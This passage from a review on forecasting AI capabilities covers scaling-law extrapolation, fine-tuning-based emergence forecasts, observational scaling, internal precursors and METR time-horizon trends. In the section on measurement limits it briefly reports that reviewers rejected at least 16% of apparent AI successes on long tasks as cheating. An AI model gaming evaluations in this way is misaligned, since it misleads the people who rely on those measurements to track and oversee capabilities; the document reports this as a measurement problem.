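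Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, reported using an empirical GP at Meta to test changes to recommendation models. A full test takes thousands of GPU-hours, so they train a scaled-down version and use the GP to predict where its learning curve will end. If the GP's standard deviation is too large relative to the prediction, they reject the forecast and recommend a full run. Ghosh and colleagues gave similar advice for the heart-cell emulator.

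The GP helped most on the larger of the two main models. For seven changes and two measures of click prediction, its average errors were 0.70 and 0.75 times the noise between repeated runs, compared with 2.15 and 1.75 from using the scaled-down result directly. On the smaller model, with 14 changes, the GP reduced the error only from 0.87 to 0.74. The scaled-down tests took 79% to 88% less compute than full runs.

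These samples are small, and the GP extrapolates over training steps at a fixed model size, not from small models to large ones. Wesanekar and colleagues assume that the relative gap between two versions of a model carries over to full size. The rejection rule also depends on the past curves. If none of them jumped, the sample covariance stays small, and the rule would not reject a forecast that misses a jump.

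### How accurately forecasters predict benchmark scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer options and differed in other ways. Lourie and colleagues conclude that when a skill has a threshold, results at small scales can't predict results at large ones, because the function that fits one part of the curve doesn't apply to the rest.

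Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. They fit accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same shape as the one for getting every token right, with compute in place of model size. If Q is 10% at 10²¹ FLOP and 25% at 10²², the formula predicts 43% at 10²³ and about 60% at 10²⁴. It also gives 2% at 10²⁰, so a steady curve of this kind can look like a flat line followed by a rise.

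The Apple researchers ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K maths problems.

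Krajewski and colleagues also tried predicting the log-probability of the right answer and then converting it to accuracy. The error was about three times as large as with the direct fit, which they attribute to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second. This counts against modelling the smoother log-probability when scores are already well above chance. Below that level, a direct fit has little usable data. They exclude every run that scores less than five points above chance because those scores are too noisy, and they find that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

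A more flexible approach is to train a neural network on other models' scores. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained one on 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. It takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities the model in that run gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve relating loss to accuracy, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores.

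Low average errors can make predictions look more accurate than they are when scores barely move. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data would have been off by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. About 90% of the network's advantage over the logistic curve came from using past scores with a flexible model, and about 10% came from the token probabilities. The network covers only classification tasks so far.

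Patel and colleagues forecast further ahead, using proxy metrics computed from experts' worked solutions. They fitted data from the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Their average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The proxy forecasts had the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, but they avoided most of the large errors. All ten forecasts came from one model with 7 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues have not tested accuracy forecasts on hard reasoning problems.

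| Forecaster | Data used | Longest extrapolation in compute | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller models at least 5 points above chance | 6.7 times | 2.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of a run | 5 times | 2.0 |
| Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of a run | 18 times | 2.4 |

The tasks and error measures differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Errors of two or three points are good enough for many planning decisions, but they are weak evidence about thresholds, because the first method excludes scores near chance and the other two average over many kinds of curve.

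Forecasts that go through pretraining loss are also sensitive to how well the small models are tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with 4 to 34 million parameters can predict the loss of larger ones. Success depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it appeared, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An untuned series of models could therefore show a false break because the small ones were further from their best achievable loss.

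Even with good tuning, long extrapolations were unreliable. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes agreed near the data but gave very different values for L₀, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. If a skill appears at a particular loss, the compute predicted to reach it depends heavily on L₀. In the earlier example, with L₀ = 1.7, reaching a loss threshold of 2.2 took about 10,000 times as much compute. It would take about 3,000 times as much if L₀ were 1.6, and about 70,000 times as much if L₀ were 1.8.

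### When every label is "not yet"

None of these forecasters trains a classifier to predict which regime a model will be in. The five-point rule that Krajewski and colleagues use comes closest, since it sorts runs by regime and fits a regression to those in the upper regime, but it needs several runs that have already crossed the threshold.

Suppose instead that a forecaster applies classify-then-emulate to four models trained with 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP, all of them labelled "not yet". The classifier uses a latent GP with a mean of zero and a length-scale of one tenfold increase in compute. If the sign of the latent function determines the label, as in the classifier of Kimpton and colleagues, a single "not yet" label gives an exact result:

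P(success at x₀) = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Here ρ is the correlation between the latent function's values at x₀ and at the labelled model. Given only the label at 10²³ FLOP, the probability of success is 29% at 10²⁴, 46% at 10²⁵ and 50% at 10²⁶. Adding the label at 10²² raises the probability at 10²⁴ only to 32%.

The 50% is just the classifier's prior. It would be the same at 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or for a skill that no amount of compute could produce. With a different prior, such as a latent mean of −2 and a variance of 3, a classifier with a squashing function would give 16% far from the data. A sloping mean would make the predicted probability of success rise with compute, but the forecaster would have to choose the slope.

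Estimating the length-scale from the labels makes the forecast worse. With a very short length-scale, the four labels are independent, and the probability that all of them are "not yet" is 1/16. With an infinite length-scale, the latent function has the same sign everywhere, and the probability is 1/2. Maximum likelihood therefore gives an infinite length-scale, and the predicted probability of success becomes zero at every scale. An ordinary GP fitted to flat scores fails in the same way. With the same data, the forecast for 10³⁰ FLOP is 50% if the forecaster fixes the length-scale and 0% if the forecaster fits it.

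The regression for successful models has no runs to train on, so it returns its prior mean and variance. Both the chance of a jump and the score after it are therefore assumptions.

### A forecast with two humps

Classify-then-emulate can still organise those assumptions well. Let P be the probability that the next model is past the threshold. Let m₀ and s₀ be the mean and standard deviation of its score if it isn't, and m₁ and s₁ the same if it is. The combined forecast has

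mean = P·m₁ + (1 − P)·m₀

variance = P·s₁² + (1 − P)·s₀² + P(1 − P)(m₁ − m₀)²

The last term is the uncertainty about which regime the model will be in. With P = 0.3, m₀ = 2% and m₁ = 60%, the mean is 19.4%, which is far from the mean of either regime, and the last term contributes a standard deviation of 26.6 points. Both figures are the same as in the empirical GP example. Reporting only the most probable regime, as the heart-cell emulator does, would give 2% and omit the 30% chance of a jump.

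The forecaster should therefore report the whole distribution. The table compares the two-humped forecast with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, using s₀ = 0.5 points and s₁ = 15 points.

| Score of the next model | Two-humped forecast | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 0% to 10% | 70% | 12% |
| 10% to 40% | 3% | 40% |
| Above 40% | 27% | 23% |

The single Gaussian assigns most of its probability to scores that are impossible or very unlikely. The two-humped forecast is more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for the skill, because it separates the 30% chance of a jump from the jump's size. NSL-PFN could produce this kind of forecast because it assigns a probability to each of 1,000 ranges, but its training would have to include more curves that break after the cutoff.

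A forecaster can estimate P from comparable skills, though it is hard to decide which skills are comparable. If six of 20 such skills rose above chance level within the next tenfold increase in compute, the estimate of P is 30%, with a standard error of about 10 points, and the forecaster can use the scores of those six to estimate m₁.

This still doesn't show where the jump will happen. If the chance of the skill appearing stays at 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, there is a 51% chance that it appears by 10²⁵ FLOP and a 12% chance that it is still absent at 10²⁹ FLOP.

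## Using fine-tuned small models to locate a threshold early

When all of a forecaster's models fail at a task, fine-tuning them, which means training them further on solved examples of that task, can sometimes produce successes. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning lets weaker models cross the threshold, and that more examples let even weaker ones cross it. The boundary is then a curve that depends on the model's pretraining loss and the number of examples. The forecaster measures part of this curve with small models and extrapolates it to the few-shot case, in which a model sees only a handful of solved examples in its prompt and gets no extra training. This is probably the closest AI research has come to a boundary-first forecast.

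### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues measure a model's scale by its pretraining loss L, because OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters had similar scores at the same loss, with or without fine-tuning. This makes the method cheaper, since checkpoints from a single training run can take the place of separately trained models. For a given number of examples, they describe the score as

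score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here E is the threshold loss, B is the score of models that haven't reached it, and A is the number of points gained for each further unit of loss. The curve has a break at E, not a jump. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. Nobody observes E directly, so they fit all five constants together to the scores of many fine-tuned models. Results from the smallest sets of examples get the most weight, because they are closest to the few-shot case. The forecast is the value of E when D equals the number of examples in the prompt, which was five to seven in the main tests.

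Here is an invented example, with k = 0.001, α = 3, C = 1.80, A = 60 points and B = 25%. Losses are in nats (natural-log units).

| Examples | Threshold loss | Score of a model with loss 2.3 | Score of a model with loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.53 | 39% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 2.24 | 25% | 39% |
| 500 | 2.04 | 25% | 27% |
| 5 (few-shot) | 1.80 | 25% | 25% |

In the few-shot case, both models score at chance, so their scores don't show where the threshold lies. With scores from enough fine-tuned models, the forecaster can recover the first three thresholds, which determine k, α and C. Setting D to 5 then gives a threshold loss of 1.80, which neither model has reached.

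However, going from 500 examples to 5 is a long extrapolation. If noise shifted the estimated threshold at 500 examples by 0.02 nats in either direction, the forecast would be 1.69 or 1.89 instead of 1.80. A forecaster who assumed that the threshold is linear in log D would predict 1.22.

### Tests on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the law using six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, all with few-shot scores close to chance. They then used the two larger models to find the actual threshold. In the fourth benchmark, CoLA, the model judges whether sentences are grammatical.

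| Benchmark | Predicted threshold | 90% interval | Actual threshold | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold, which was Snell and colleagues' criterion for success. To measure how far ahead the method works, they repeated the fit without the later checkpoints. The last column is the compute of the first model past the threshold divided by that of the best model in the earliest successful fit. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 4.3 is about eleven months of warning and a factor of 1.9 is about five. They note that OpenAI has reported forecasts over a factor of 1,000 for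 skills that had already begun to improve.

An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in training compute. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ in loss by 0.1 nats, and the larger one took 2.6 times as much compute to train.

The intervals seem too narrow. The actual threshold fell outside the 90% interval on MMLU and CoLA. If the intervals had the right coverage, two or more misses out of four would happen only about 5% of the time. A second method, which refits the law to random resamples of the data, gave intervals that missed the threshold on the same two benchmarks.

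Small changes to the data could greatly increase a forecast's error. Removing the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The interval did not reflect this error, because 95% of the thresholds used to compute it were more than 0.85 nats from the truth. Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned on two random samples of each size. Using only the first sample of each size gave an error of 1.557 nats, while using only the second gave 0.035. A forecaster with only one sample of each size could not have known whether the error was large or small.

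Every test also used a task that larger models do learn, so the tests can't show how often the method would predict a threshold that models never reach. The formula always gives a threshold, much like the method that found collapse dates in artificial climate records with no tipping point. It can predict that models will never learn a task only by giving a threshold below the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach, and estimates of that minimum are unreliable.

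The law did better at comparing training data. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, by their loss on the same held-out text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they predicted MMLU thresholds of 2.25 for the first version and 2.31 for the second. The actual values were 2.23 and 2.32. The second version starts to improve at a higher loss, as predicted, so a developer could have chosen the better dataset without training a large model on either.

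### A forecast for harder programming problems

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast without knowing the answer. APPS is a set of difficult programming problems, and LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved only 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of them with few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning moved the threshold on APPS too. They used the law to predict that the few-shot threshold was about 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss.

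They converted this loss to a model size with a scaling law fitted to the LLaMA 2 family. The most likely size was 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of about 250 to 500 billion. Resampling the data gave a wider interval of 225 to 830 billion. Neither interval accounts for error in the scaling law, and at these sizes an error of 0.1 nats would change the estimated size roughly threefold.

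The fit used only three pretrained models, the fewest that can determine a curve with a break. The forecast can't be checked without a larger model trained on the same text, so the result shows that the method can produce an estimate for a hard task, but not that the estimate is right.

### Does the curve continue to the few-shot case?

Independent evidence supports the shift itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) fine-tuned models from many families on the same examples. Among models released before November 2023, fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered the MMLU threshold from about 10²² FLOP to 6 × 10²⁰, a factor of 17. GSM8K followed a similar pattern. They didn't try to predict the few-shot threshold from the fine-tuned thresholds, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of that forecast.

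Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also show that the few-shot threshold can move. At the same compute, models released after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same examples, the difference almost disappeared. They conclude that developers of the newer models had, deliberately or not, included more material resembling the tests in pretraining. A forecast based on the older models would have put the threshold too late for the newer ones, even if the law behind it had been exactly right for the older models.

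Another problem is that the law treats a prompt with five examples as if it were fine-tuning on five examples. Snell and colleagues found that going from zero to five examples in the prompt did not move the threshold on MMLU. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a few extra inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yet even a very restricted change to the weights moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. Prompting and fine-tuning may therefore work differently, in which case the fine-tuning curve need not lead to the threshold for prompting.

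This mismatch did little harm on the four tasks tested. The forecasts hardly changed when Snell and colleagues set D to values between one example and ten times the number in the prompt. But four tasks are too few to show that the curve continues smoothly for skills in general.

Snell and colleagues can't say whether fine-tuning moves the threshold by bringing out an ability that is already present or by speeding up the learning of a new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens circuits the model already has. If that is generally true, the method should work best for skills whose components small models already have. It might give no early signal for a skill that depends on a mechanism found only in large models.

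Loss may also be an incomplete measure of scale. Baherwani and colleagues found that among Pythia models of the same size, the random seed affected when a run learned a narrow skill and sometimes whether it learned it at all. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion.

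Such a reversal would bend the part of the curve the forecaster can observe, but might not change the few-shot threshold. The checkpoints in the four tests were trained on at most about 330 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 2,000 for the model in this example, so the tests don't cover such heavily trained models.

For some safety questions, the extrapolation is unnecessary. If a small model can do something dangerous after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, anyone with the model's weights and similar examples can give it that ability now. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for fine-tuned models may be preferable for purposes such as safety. Researchers can fit those laws using only the part of the boundary they can observe.

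### A capability score from public models

Another way to get data near a threshold is to combine many families of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation. The first accounted for nearly 80% by itself and roughly measures general ability. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

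Within a family, each combined score S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Performance on a new task then follows one S-shaped curve for all of them:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is the logistic function and the β's and α are constants to fit. Putting dozens of models on one scale fills the wide gaps within each family and can show that an apparent jump is a steep but continuous rise.

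Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested it on 30 larger ones. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute alone, and often worked even when the models in the fit scored only slightly above chance. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect.

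They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. This is stronger evidence than the emergence law has so far, because that law's forecasts were all made after the results were known.

However, the method needs some models that have begun to improve, because the data can't determine the β's if every model scores at chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' findings about newer models suggest that the combined scores may reflect familiarity with the tests as well as ability.

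### Separate curves for easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo object that most forecasts of this kind include models beyond the threshold. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below it. They use the same probability-based score as in their study of question difficulty. They fit one polynomial in log compute to the scores on the easiest third of a benchmark's questions and another to the scores on the hardest third, then extend both beyond the threshold and average them. Accuracy is nearly linear in this score, so they estimate the relation from the small models and use it to convert the forecast score into accuracy.

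Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise on MMLU, which an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well, but only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted that the improvement would accelerate.

These results depend on choices that a real forecaster would have to make without knowing the large models' scores. Wu and Lo set the threshold by looking at where accuracy rises, which requires those scores. When they cut off the data earlier, most of the forecasts held up, but one of the MMLU forecasts did not.

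The degree of the polynomials mattered more. The method used degree 5 for easy questions and degree 2 for hard ones. Fits with degree 7 for easy questions and degrees 4 and 6 for hard ones forecast poorly. A degree-2 curve that falls and then levels off has to rise again, so part of the predicted recovery comes from the formula. The method has also been limited to multiple-choice tasks, because other tasks need a different continuous score.

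### A warning from inside the model

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when a skill will appear during a training run already under way. The skill is induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Before a transformer can do this, it usually develops an attention head that focuses on the previous token. This head is the precursor, an internal signal that researchers can measure before the skill appears.

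In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor appeared about 975 steps earlier, or roughly 15% of training, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs acquired induction. The training loss predicted that order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

The 975-step gap changed with the learning rate and batch size, so Howe replaced it with a ratio. Induction appears at about 1.19 times the precursor's step, so a precursor at step 5,000 would predict induction at about step 5,950. The interval around this ratio, fixed in advance, contained the result in all five runs at a new learning rate.

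This study measured false alarms, which the tests of the emergence law did not. Howe trained 33 models that could not learn induction, for example because the text had no repetition or the model had only one layer. The precursor alone gave a false alarm in all ten of these models trained on an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms in the 33 models. With so few cases, the actual rate could still be as high as about 9%.

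According to Howe, the method has not been shown to work on frontier models. Most skills that worry developers have no known precursor, and a company that trains one very large model has no failed runs for comparison. The method also predicts when a model will learn a skill during a training run, not how large a model must be to learn it. Like the emergence law, it assumes that a relationship will hold in a new setting, in this case the ratio between precursor and skill.

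### When the task has no training data

Fine-tuning needs solved examples, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note are expensive or unavailable for many tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) offers a partial substitute that needs one solved example. The method first trains the model on that example, rewarding correct answers. The model then answers the benchmark's other questions repeatedly, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often to each one.

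On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, this raised models from low scores to accuracy comparable to that of doctors. It also avoids the sensitivity of ordinary fine-tuning to the choice of training examples. On a maths test, accuracy changed by more than 16% depending on which set of 1,000 examples was used. That sensitivity is also a problem for the emergence law, because a different set of examples could produce a different curve.

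But rewarding the most common answer works only if that answer is usually right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the training reinforces the right answer, but if it is right 2% of the time and makes one particular mistake 10% of the time, the training reinforces the mistake. Wang and Heckel warn that this stage can fail in models without a minimum of competence, which models far below a threshold are likely to lack. The method also has no equivalent of D, the number of examples, which a forecaster can vary to trace the boundary.

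A forecaster can instead use a related task that does have data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes forecasts from proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose results correlate with skills that appear later. That correlation can only be measured for skills that have already appeared, so forecasters have to assume it holds for a new one. Patel and colleagues describe another method, rBridge, which scores a small model against a stronger model's written reasoning and so can't help with a skill that no model has.

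Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may work less well for skills that consist of many others. For example, an AI agent that carries out a long project has to plan, use tools and correct its own mistakes. A forecaster could fine-tune on each component separately, but would still have to assume how the components combine.

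## Trend lines of frontier models since 2024

Public forecasts of AI progress usually extrapolate a measure that combines many tasks. Two especially popular measures are the length of task a model can complete and a capability score computed from dozens of benchmarks. Both rose steadily for years and then seem to have sped up around 2024. Few forecasters predicted the change, although it was fairly easy to see afterwards.

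### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each model by its 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined this as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

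P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two values make β about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 95% chance of completing a four-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

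The curve is smooth, but results on individual tasks mostly aren't. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### One score from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale, although no single benchmark can separate both the weakest and the strongest of them. They assume that

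score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted all the C's, D's and α's together to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

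The S-shaped link can make steady progress look sudden on any one benchmark. For example, an invented benchmark might have a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 4.

| Year | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.05 | 90% |
| 4 | 3.60 | 99% |

Capability rises by the same amount every year, but the score gains 9 points in the first year and 40 in each of the next two. The method works less well for benchmarks that almost every model fails. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve.

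The combined score, C, also predicts METR's time horizon fairly well. The horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), so a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies it by 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months.

### How an average hides jumps

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and each task has a compute threshold below which models always fail it and above which they always solve it. If the thresholds are spread evenly over four tenfold increases in compute, the average score rises by 25 points with each tenfold increase, and each jump adds only half a point. A straight line would predict the average almost perfectly, but it would not show which task models will solve next.

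Individual skills can appear suddenly even when the average trend line is smooth. The average would jump only if many tasks had nearly the same threshold, perhaps because they all depended on one missing skill. A smooth average therefore gives little reassurance to a forecaster concerned about a particular dangerous ability.

### Doubling times and comparable series

METR's original data, for models from 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of about 7 months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported shorter doubling times for the latest two years. METR introduced a larger task set in January 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit to those results after a correction in March. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling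 time of about 3.6 months.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 7 months | METR (2026) |
| 2024 | Original | 6.1 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | Original | 4.4 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| From 2023 | Enlarged set | 4.2 months | Metavert |
| As of November 2026 | New, harder tasks | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |

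Over a 24-month forecast, the horizon grows about 11-fold with a 7-month doubling time and about 100-fold with a 3.6-month one.

But the rows aren't one continuous series. METR warns against comparing growth rates between the original and enlarged sets over the whole period, because it didn't re-measure the models from before 2023. The November tasks differ from both sets. On the enlarged set, Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the best models would have reached about 70 hours by November, but Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours. The February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder than earlier ones of the same length. Joining the two sets of numbers would produce a false slowdown.

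Growth rates measured on one set of tasks are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

However, each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady improvement would therefore make time horizons grow unusually fast while models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. This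 can't explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the best horizon was already about an hour by then.

Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR considers horizons above 16 hours on the enlarged task set unreliable, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Cheating is another problem, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks. Work that needs judgement is even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

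### Was there a change of slope in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two joined line segments to the combined scores of the best models and estimated the date of the break from the data. In April 2024, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was an increase by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 they required to call a change an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues' method also produces many false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study.

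Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the earlier models and scored its predictions for the following six months, then added a model and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the best description used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

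Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of scores from before the change. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

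A forecast depends heavily on whether the change was a jump or a steeper slope. A one-off fourfold jump is two doublings, equal to about 7 months of progress at the 3.6-month rate. If the horizon keeps doubling every 7 months but also jumps fourfold once during a year, it grows 13-fold that year, the same as with a doubling time of 3.2 months. A forecaster who mistook the jump for a faster trend would predict another 13-fold rise the next year, when the horizon would actually grow 3.3-fold.

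Two critics question what the break in the trend means. One, nostalgebraist, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the line for the best models follows whichever company is ahead. By this account, OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, possibly for the same reason.

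Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of capability has equal intervals. Nobody knows, for example, whether going from 1.6 to 1.8 on a capability scale is as big an improvement as going from 2.4 to 2.6, and compressing the upper part of the scale would make the bent line straight. This is a serious problem for any claim about acceleration, but nostalgebraist's observation partly answers it, because no single change to the scale can straighten both companies' lines if they bend at different levels of capability.

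### Seeing a change before and after it happens

In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the slope within two or three months of its start. The method needs data from both sides of the break, so it cannot be used before the break occurs.

They also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving. Every later model that set a new record was a reasoning model. A straight line through the earlier scores slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose the date to make the test as hard as possible, and the modest error shows that missing a change of slope does little harm at first, though the error grows with time. If the doubling time changed from 7 months to 3.6, a forecast from the old trend would be too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months and by a factor of 9 after two years.

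### Compute and other causes

The simplest explanation for faster progress would be faster growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two observations, that both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. It follows that

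growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

A partial test of this used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which compute varied but the algorithms stayed nearly the same. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but levelled off somewhat at the top. Ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8.

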